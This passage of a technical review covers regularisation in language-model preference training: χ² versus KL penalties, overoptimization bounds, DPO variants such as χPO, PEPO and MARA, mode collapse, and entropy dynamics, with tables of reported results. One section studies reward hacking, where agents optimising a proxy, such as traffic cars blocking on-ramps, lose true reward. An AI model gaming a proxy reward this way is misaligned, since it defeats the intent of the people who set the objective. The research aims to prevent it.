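The factor 3/2 corrects a small error in Huang and colleagues' proof, which assumes that KL never exceeds χ². A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1/2 is a counterexample, because its KL is 0.69 and its χ² divergence is 0.5. KL never exceeds twice χ², and this weaker bound is enough to prove the theorem with a slightly larger constant.

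### What the guarantee costs

Like the earlier bounds for preference data, this one grows exponentially with the reward range R. The number of comparisons needed scales with e^(4R), a factor of 55 for R = 1 and 490 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues consider this growth intrinsic to the preference model. The guarantee also needs the Bradley-Terry assumption, since a later section shows that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences.

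The constants are also large. If R = 1, V = 2, C^π = 5 and L = 100, which is modest for a neural network, then guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with the published constants takes about 50 billion comparisons. The theorem shows how the error scales with coverage, but it does not give a useful guarantee for any realistic training run.

The best β depends on the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, which the developer does not know. A β chosen without this knowledge still gives a guarantee against every policy, but the bound grows with C^π instead of √(C^π). Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies derived from a class of reward models, some single β achieves the better rate against all comparison policies, but they know of no way to find that β from data.

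Realizability is equally hard to verify, because the network must be able to represent the mixed optimum exactly and this optimum changes with β. Developers can limit V by removing policies with extreme ratios, but checking all pairs of responses is impractical, and clipping each implicit reward separately could remove the optimum from the policy class.

### The four-response example

Huang and colleagues' earlier example shows how the two penalties behave when the data miss an important response. Response a₀ has reference probability 1/2 and earns a reward of 1/2, while a₁ and a₂ each have reference probability 1/(2n). The learner knows that one of a₁ and a₂ earns 1 and the other earns 0, and that the remaining response, a₃, earns 0. In fact a₁ earns 1, but if the data contain neither a₁ nor a₂, the learner may wrongly settle on a₂.

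Even then, a good algorithm should do nearly as well as a₀, which the data cover well. Under the wrong reward, the KL-optimal policy gives a₀ probability

1 / (1 + e^(1/(2β))/n + (1 − 1/n) e^(−1/(2β))).

At β = 1/(2 log n), the middle term is exactly 1, so a₀ and a₂ each have probability almost 1/2. The loss against a₀ is about 1/4, however large n is, and it rises towards 1/2 as β falls.

The mixed penalty limits a₂ to (1 + 1/β)/(2n). For β = 1/√n, this limit is about 1/(2√n), and the loss is of order 1/√n. The table gives exact results for n = 1,000.

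| β | Probability of a₀, KL | Loss, KL | Probability of a₀, mixed | Loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145, or 1/log n | 0.94 | 0.030 | 0.87 | 0.063 |
| 0.072, or 1/(2 log n) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 0.032, or 1/√n | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

In the first row, the KL policy also has a loss of about 1/√n at β = 1/log n, so this example alone does not rule out KL. To rule it out, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt on which a₀ is better than the alternatives by only log 2/(2 log n). A policy needs a small β to exploit such a small difference. With both prompts, any β up to 1/(2 log n) gives a loss of at least 1/16 on the datasets that mislead the learner, and any larger β gives a loss of at least log 2/(16 log n). Squaring the number of comparisons only halves this second bound, whereas it would reduce a loss of order 1/√n from, for example, 0.01 to 0.0001.

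The KL policy in the example is the exact RLHF optimum for a reward model with scores between 0 and 1, so the failure is not specific to DPO. The example supports Song and colleagues' conjecture that single-policy coverage is too weak for RLHF with a KL penalty, at least when the aim is high true reward. If β stays fixed, more data eventually removes the overoptimization. In the single-prompt example, n must be much larger than e^(1/(2β)), which is about 150 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.01.

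The example also reproduces a known symptom of DPO. For β below 1/(2 log n), DPO shifts probability from every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, to a₂, which is not in the dataset. This resembles the likelihood displacement described earlier, but the cause here is a restricted set of reward functions rather than similar token vectors. χPO makes a₀ more likely in the same range of β.

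### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another proposed remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which favours policies that give high probability to the reference's responses. According to Huang and colleagues, the three groups that proposed it in 2024 derived it from the pessimistic problem of choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward. The derivation swaps the order of maximising over policies and minimising over rewards. The swap is valid if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Neural networks of a fixed architecture generally do not form such a set.

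In the four-response example, the set contains only two reward functions. When the data include neither a₁ nor a₂, the two corresponding policies have the same DPO loss. They also have the same supervised loss, because the reference gives a₁ and a₂ equal probability. Adding the supervised term therefore cannot favor either policy, whatever its weight, and the method has the same losses as DPO.

The result would change if the set also contained the average of the two rewards, which gives a₁ and a₂ a reward of 1/2 each. The supervised term would then favour the corresponding policy, which rarely produces either response. The method therefore fails in this example because the learner cannot represent its uncertainty. Convexity is sufficient for the guarantee, and the example does not show that the supervised term is useless in practice.

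### Experiments on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation dataset, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
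| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty, where the theory predicts more overoptimization. χPO also stayed closer to the reference in KL at the same β. Its win rate still fell by about eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

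The experiments used a modified version of the theorem's algorithm. Large density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the link function z^α + γ log z, clipped the ratios, and searched over α = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. The reported settings seem to use α = 1/4 in five of the six rows. For R = 1 and β = 0.005, using α = 1/4 raises the cap on the density ratio from 201 to about 1.6 billion, though KL alone would allow 7 × 10^86. Huang and colleagues state that such intermediate penalties have similar guarantees with slower rates.

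χPO had these additional parameters to tune and DPO did not, which may have helped χPO slightly but cannot plausibly explain a difference of 50 points. The conference version by Huang and colleagues calls χPO a "theoretical algorithm", while the longer version calls it practical. The need for a modified link function supports the more cautious description. Rashidinejad and Tian's chat experiments, described earlier, provide a separate test of χPO.

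### When another model wrote the data

χPO assumes that π_ref supplied the responses. Developers often break this assumption by training a small model on responses from larger ones. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. The developer cannot compute the probabilities that such proprietary models gave to their responses.

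When the data comes from models other than π_ref, the χ² penalty measures how well π_ref covers the policy rather than how well the data does. Suppose π_ref gives a response probability 0.5, but the models that generated the data produce it once in a million samples. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of 2 against π_ref and one million against the data. The penalty is therefore small even though the dataset almost certainly contains no information about the response.

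Barla and colleagues' alternative, PEPO, can be used without knowing the data policy. It splits the preference data into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. To produce a response, it uses the lowest probability that any of these policies gives, after correcting for each policy's average implicit reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A response therefore gets little weight if only one policy gives it a high probability. For finite sets of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends only on single-policy coverage by the unknown data policy. In their tests, PEPO improved on DPO for three models with seven or eight billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

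PEPO also depends on the learner's support, because a response survives only if every policy in the ensemble gives it positive probability. The theorem ensures this condition holds by restricting the candidates to policies with bounded log ratios. Near-deterministic policies can still make sampling slow. Suppose, ignoring the correction, that three policies each give a different response 98% probability and the other two responses 1% each. The lowest probability is 1% for all three responses, so the combined policy is uniform. PEPO samples from one of the policies and rejects most of the results, so it needs about 100 attempts for a 95% chance of accepting a response.

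*LatentCP-DPO* (2026), another pessimistic variant of DPO, builds uncertainty sets for the unobserved reward differences. It too assumes finite log ratios for every candidate policy, so it does not cover a learner that gives zero probability to relevant responses.

### χ² penalties on visited states

A related result covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxy rewards that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy but earning less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, the trained cars blocked motorway on-ramps, which raised the average speed but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

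Their theorem uses the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, with less weight on later steps. Let C be the coverage coefficient between the occupancy measures of the new and base policies, and let ρ > 0 be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. If the new policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))],

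with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. For ρ = 0.9 and C = 2, a proxy gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. For C = 101, the necessary gain is 4.4. The theorem allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about rare states. It does not promise that any policy reaches the necessary gain, and applying it requires an estimate of ρ.

A penalty on action probabilities alone cannot give a similar guarantee in general, because the effects of small changes in action can accumulate. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise occupancy instead. They train a classifier to distinguish states visited by the two policies and use its output to estimate the density ratio.

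The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. For RLHF, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
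| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In the glucose and pandemic simulators, most of the improvement came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and the choice between χ² and KL mattered much less. The gridworld was the main exception. When Laidlaw and colleagues based the penalty on states alone, KL did slightly better than χ² on the pandemic task (−10.24 against −10.68).

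The RLHF scores for KL and χ² were also too close to tell apart, since the standard deviation for KL was 0.27. Action and occupancy penalties are identical in this setting, because the whole response counts as one action and the conversation then ends. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold multi-turn conversations.

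## Why the standard objectives have concentrated optima

The guarantees in the previous two sections limit lost reward, but a policy can satisfy them while giving almost all its probability to one response. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked whether such concentration comes from faulty training or from the objective itself. They found that, at common settings, even the policy that perfect optimisation would produce is concentrated.

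### Unequal and equal rewards

Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the log-ratio formula makes the higher-reward response e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. An error of 0.1 in a learned reward would have the same effect.

When the reference probabilities also differ, β determines which response the optimum favours. In one of their examples, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference produces the first about 6.7 times as often as the second. The optimum makes them equally likely at β = 0.13. It favours the first at higher values of β and the second at lower ones. At β = 0.01, the second is about ten billion times as likely as the first.

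In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, so the reward term cancels when we compare two correct answers, leaving only the ratio of their probabilities under the reference. If the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum, at every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but never shifts probability from the more common correct answer to the rarer one. Better exploration would not change this, because the optimum doesn't depend on how the learner finds it.

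*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the optimum has the same form as in RLHF if, instead of penalizing KL, we require a minimum average reward and choose the policy closest to the reference in KL. An entropy bonus narrows the gap in probability between equally good answers. A bonus as strong as the KL penalty reduces the ratio of 15 to √15, or about 3.9, but also makes poor answers more likely.

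### Why forward KL does not equalise correct answers

The textbook description of reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering" applies when a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, has to approximate a target with several peaks. A flexible model can match all the peaks under either divergence, so the description is not a good reason to expect a forward-KL penalty to preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that a penalty towards the reference helps to determine the target, rather than only fitting a fixed one.

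With a forward-KL penalty, and if some response in the reference's support earns the highest reward, the optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference ratio. The same holds for the χ² penalty of the previous section, and for any penalty that averages a smooth convex function of π/π_ref over the reference's responses. At the optimum, the ratio π/π_ref then depends only on the reward.

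However, forward KL reduces the probability of lower-reward responses much less than reverse KL does. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, it makes the better response about 200 times as likely, while reverse KL makes it 10^43 times as likely. In general, Λ exceeds the highest reward by at most β, so for rewards between 0 and R, every response keeps at least β/(R + β) of its reference probability. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this floor is one eleventh, compared with 0.000045 under reverse KL.

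This difference helps reconcile GX-Chen and colleagues with Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that a well-chosen divergence can reduce the loss of diversity in RLVR. Changing the divergence can keep answers that the reference already gives fairly often within practical support, but it cannot make a rare correct answer as common as the usual one.

Forward KL also has a weakness outside the reference's support, where it applies no penalty. Suppose the three earlier responses have rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1, and a reward model assigns a reward of 2 to a fourth response that the reference never produces. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum gives this fourth response about 94% of the probability, while the reverse-KL optimum gives it none.

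### Raising the reward of rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum treats all good responses alike. For each batch of samples from the learner, it works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for a good response, such as a reward of 1 for a checked answer or an upper percentile of the batch's scores.
2. Among the samples that reach the threshold, choose the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor z.
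3. Replace the reward of every good sample y with r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards unchanged.
4. Run the usual reinforcement learning update.

If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.01 and β is 0.1, the rarer one now receives a reward of 1.27 instead of 1. The increase exactly offsets its lower reference probability, so with a fixed anchor the optimum gives both answers the same probability.

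Cancelling this preference also removes some protection. With bounded rewards, the ordinary KL optimum has a bounded density ratio relative to π_ref, but MARA's bonus grows without limit as π_ref(y) shrinks. Suppose a response has reference probability 10^-20 and a reward model wrongly scores it above the threshold. MARA's optimum would make that response as likely as the anchor. The learner is unlikely to sample it in the first place, but the method is still safer with a reliable checker than with a learned reward.

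In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B was asked to output a random integer, 1 or 2, and was rewarded for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL-regularised training, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, the model produced the two numbers almost equally often in many runs.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward. The table compares MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which score each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The second reward model was not used in training.

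| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Functionally distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The higher scores from the second reward model are evidence against overoptimization, at least here. The evidence on diversity is weaker. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly differs from the others, and no trained model recovered the base model's semantic diversity. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the existing method, REINVENT, with about the same structural variety.

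A less ambitious aim is to preserve the reference policy's mix of correct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) tests a conditional KL penalty that regularises only the distribution among correct responses. Training with this penalty gave higher accuracy than training with an ordinary KL penalty that preserved the distribution about equally well.

### How expected return separates equal outcomes

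In the experiment with two numbers, the policy collapses more than the optimum requires. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them, and the rarer number should disappear only if the base model hardly ever produced it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation based on the path training takes.

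They study a softmax policy that chooses directly among final outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward, with no penalty. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Then

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger p, so it gains more. Without a penalty, every mixture of the best outcomes is optimal, so nothing in the objective opposes this drift.

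For example, suppose A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the policy starts with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so A is 1.25 times as likely as B. Solving the equations shows that A is twice as likely as B by the time C has fallen to 0.3%, and six times as likely when C reaches 0.01%. The ratio grows without limit, but ever more slowly, because the advantages of A and B shrink as C becomes less likely.

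Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds whatever the entropy bonus or KL penalty. A KL penalty adds its own term to the gradient, and if the starting policy is the reference, the optimum of the penalised objective keeps A and B at five to four. In practice, a weak penalty may correct the drift too slowly to matter.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats this divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The log ratio then changes at the rate

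(r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) Σ r_k.

When two outcomes have equal rewards, the second term pulls their probabilities together. If no reward is negative and at least one is positive, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards, which makes all correct answers equally likely when wrong answers earn zero. With graded rewards, this target can put too much probability on low-reward outcomes. If one outcome earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.1 each, the best outcome receives only about 1% of the probability.

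The practical version adds one step to GRPO, dividing each correct sample's reward by the frequency of its answer in the group. Suppose a group of eight samples contains answer A six times, answer B once and a wrong answer once, and both A and B are correct. Each A receives 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and the single B receives 1/0.125, or 8, so the two answers receive the same total reward. A minimum frequency keeps the divisor from becoming too small. An answer that does not appear in the group receives nothing, so the method still depends on the learner's practical support.

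Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, and measured the share of the valid answers that appeared among its samples. This share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean expressions. The gain depends on tuning. On causal graphs, with the same minimum frequency, the share was 18% for groups of four, 44% for 16 and 26% for 32.

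The method also outperformed REINVENT at drug design, but its results cannot be compared with MARA's because REINVENT performed so differently in the two sets of experiments. On the task that restricts the permitted chemical reactions, REINVENT found 5,433 qualifying molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments but only one in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

### When people disagree

Equal rewards are rare in RLHF, where people disagree about which answer is better. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should reproduce the split in their preferences. They call a policy preference matching if each response's probability is proportional to exp r(y). So if y₁ and y₂ are the only options and 60% of people prefer y₁, the policy gives y₁ 60% of the time.

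KL-regularised RLHF does not generally do this, even with a perfect reward model. For a 60/40 split, the log-ratio formula gives these shares for y₁.

| Reference share of y₁ | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |

At β = 1, only a uniform reference gives 60%. Tuning β does not solve the problem, because different pairs need different values. With a 10% reference share, β = 0.156 gives 60%, but the same β gives 93% when the reference is uniform. With a 90% reference share, no positive β gives 60%.

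Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the optimal policy gives almost no weight to a minority's preference. It occurs at β = 1 when the reference strongly favours one response, which they found to be common. For random pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference's relative preference was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more even. Differences in length may again explain this.

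To find an objective that does match preferences, they look for a bonus b(π(y)) to add to the reward. At the optimum, r + b(π) + π b′(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Together these conditions form a differential equation, and its solution is

b(π) = −log π + c₁ + c₂/π.

The last two terms do not affect the optimum, because their averages are the same for every policy. The remaining term is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, which does not depend on the reference.

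Without the reference, the method produces garbled text. Nearly all of the roughly 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens are meaningless, and the matching policy would put most of its probability on them unless their rewards were hundreds of points lower. For the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is) rose from about 7 with ordinary RLHF to 2,344 with this method.

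The conditional version therefore applies the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. The reference's support still determines which responses count as ordinary, but the reference no longer determines how probability is divided among them. The thresholds in the experiments, 0.1 to 0.5, seem to apply to single tokens, since hardly any complete response is that likely. The theorem is about complete responses, so it does not directly cover this use.

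Xiao and colleagues measured success by the KL divergence between the language model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. At β = 1, the conditional method lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A value of 1.57 is still large, about what would result if the language model were certain of an option to which the reward model gives a 21% probability. For Llama-2-7B, the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The method therefore brought the model's pairwise preferences closer to the reward model's without making its output more random overall.

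### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference data can concentrate the optimum further if raters favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where α measures this typicality bias. Putting this reward into the KL-regularised optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Two equally good responses no longer keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If one was twice as likely as the other and α is 0.57, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 at β = 1 and to about 104 at β = 0.1. Fitting the reward more accurately does not help, because the bias is part of people's preferences.

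To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, which rates correctness and helpfulness separately. Responses with higher probability per token under a base model received higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. This is good evidence of an association, but some of the measured bias may be a preference for better writing, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear text may also be more probable. The estimates also use log probabilities per token, while the formula uses complete responses, so the calculation above only illustrates the mechanism.

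Their remedy changes only the prompt, which asks for several responses and their probabilities instead of one response. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct prompting. Models asked directly to name a US state kept giving a few answers, such as California and Texas, while the probabilities stated under the new prompt were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus. The trained model therefore still has much of the base model's variety under a different prompt. But the distribution for the original prompt is just as concentrated, so a coverage condition for that prompt is no easier to satisfy.

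### When concentration is a fault

Concentration is correct when one answer is best. A policy that always gives the right answer to an arithmetic problem loses nothing, and even when a theorem has many valid proofs, a user who needs one is well served by the same proof each time. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and want preference matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste. Even on those prompts, someone who asks for a single recommendation may not want the minority's choice 40% of the time.

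A deterministic answer can also represent disagreement by describing it. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know how its customers divide, and it could learn this from a model that always reports a 60/40 split. Concentration is a fault when the samples themselves have to vary, as in simulated surveys, where each call to the model stands for one respondent. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts calling for a uniform choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option.

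Brainstorming and drug discovery need variety because a second copy of a good idea or molecule is worth little. The standard objective scores each sample separately, so it doesn't reward differences among the answers in a batch. But more variety is not always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more diverse than the target distribution.

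Later training also needs variety, even for tasks with one best answer, because the concentrated policy may become the reference for the next stage. If each stage reaches its optimum with the same rewards and the same β, k stages have the same result as one stage with a penalty of β/k. Suppose β = 0.1 and two responses start out equally likely, with rewards that differ by 0.1. The better response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other after one stage and about 22,000 times as likely after ten.

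## How gradient updates lower entropy during training

Training can concentrate probability more than the objective alone would, because the policy trains on its own samples. Each update raises the probability of the responses in a batch that score above average, so the policy samples them more often and later updates reinforce them again. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses become less likely, including correct ones that did not appear in the batch.

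### The covariance rule

For a softmax policy, the effect of one small update on entropy has a simple form. Let z_a be the logit of token a. If each logit changes by a small amount Δz_a, the probability of a changes by about π_a(Δz_a − E[Δz]), where E is the average over tokens sampled from π. Substituting this into the entropy H = −Σ π_a log π_a gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π_a (Δz_a − E[Δz]) log π_a = −Cov(log π, Δz).

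Entropy falls when the logits that rise tend to belong to tokens that are already probable.

To predict ΔH from rewards, we also need to know how an update changes the logits. If every logit in every context were a separate parameter, a plain gradient step with learning rate η would change z_a by ηπ_aA_a, where A_a is the token's advantage over the policy's average reward, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA).

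*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to explain entropy collapse. In Sinha and colleagues' analysis, the same logit changes make the probabilities of equally good answers diverge. For natural policy gradient, which rescales the step, the covariance is between log π and A alone.

Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and only A leads to a correct answer. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The table shows one average update with η = 0.1.

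| Token | Probability | Advantage | Logit change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.5 | +0.025 | 0.510 |
| B | 0.400 | −0.5 | −0.020 | 0.390 |
| C | 0.100 | −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.099 |

The covariance between log π and πA is 0.036, so the rule predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0036, and the exact fall is 0.0038. If only C were correct, the covariance would be negative and entropy would rise by 0.0019. The rise would be temporary because rewarding C lowers entropy once C dominates.

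When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier prompts, where the model's most probable responses are usually correct. A model that is usually right becomes more certain as it learns, so some loss of entropy is normal.

### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also measured how accuracy and entropy change together. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and coding problems. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. The first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

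For each model and task, they fitted the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on the test problems and H is average token entropy. The constant a sets how much accuracy the model gains as entropy falls, and b − a is the predicted accuracy at zero entropy. Suppose a model scores 20% at an entropy of 0.60 and 35% at 0.25. Then a is about 28 and b about 71, in percentage points, so the curve predicts a ceiling of 43%.

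The constants differ between models and training datasets. In the Qwen2.5 family, they change smoothly with the logarithm of model size. They were nearly the same when Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different algorithms. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

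This regularity describes one kind of run and does not show that higher accuracy always requires lower entropy. Cui and colleagues note that other models and data sources have shown different patterns. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial value of about 0.37. Entropy fell sharply, recovered and then fluctuated around that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and surpassed that of the run without the bonus.

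Models can still reach good accuracy when entropy is low. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), one algorithm drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark, up from 36% before training. Across six algorithms and two model sizes, the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy.

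### Conflicting tests of the covariance rule

Four groups have compared the covariance with measured changes in entropy, and their results appear to conflict.

| Test | Covariance of log probability with | Entropy change measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Advantage, for whole responses | From step to step | Two curves of similar shape |
| Jin and colleagues | Advantage, for tokens | From step to step | Generally weak rank correlations |
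| Hao and colleagues | Advantage, for tokens | For single tokens, at each update | Correlations between about 0 and 0.05 |
| Yu and colleagues | Logit change, over the full vocabulary | Between saved checkpoints | R² = 0.937 |

The third row comes from *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested three Qwen models. Yu and colleagues compared 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 runs. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 pairs, with a median relative error of 12.7%.

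Yu and colleagues' formula contains the logit change Δz, and they call their analysis "finite-difference", which implies that they measured this change after training. Unlike the other groups, they therefore test only the first equation, ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz), which follows from calculus for any small logit change, whatever caused it. Their high R² shows that the changes between checkpoints were small enough for the approximation to work, but it is not evidence that advantages predict the logit changes.

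That second step fails in the work of Jin and colleagues and of Hao and colleagues. Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Jin and colleagues did not test it by rerunning the experiment with plain gradient descent.

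Other causes are also plausible. Contexts in a real network share parameters, so an update on one token also changes the logits of other tokens. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula that includes the interactions between possible next tokens in the same context. This formula reduces to the simple rule only when these interactions vanish.

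Hao and colleagues blame how the covariance is estimated. The derivation takes the covariance over the possible next tokens in a single context. A training batch rarely contains several samples from the same context, so the practical version takes it over all tokens in the batch, as if all contexts had similar entropy. Their estimator uses the entropy of each context and reached correlations of about 0.4, which is much better but still accounts for only about 16% of the variance.

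Single steps are also noisier than the longer intervals between checkpoints. The results therefore seem to conflict mostly because each group measured something different. We can calculate the entropy change accurately from the change in logits, but predicting it from the rewards before an update is much harder.

### Positive and negative updates

Actual training computes updates from a few sampled tokens instead of using the average update. If the learner samples token y with advantage A, the update changes y's logit by ηA(1 − π_y) and the logit of every other token v by −ηAπ_v. The table shows the four main cases for the same three tokens, with η = 0.1 and advantages of 1 or −1.

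| Update | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.521 | 0.381 | 0.098 | −0.008 |
| Reward C | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.113 | +0.019 |
| Penalise A | 0.479 | 0.419 | 0.102 | +0.006 |
| Penalise C | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.088 | −0.019 |

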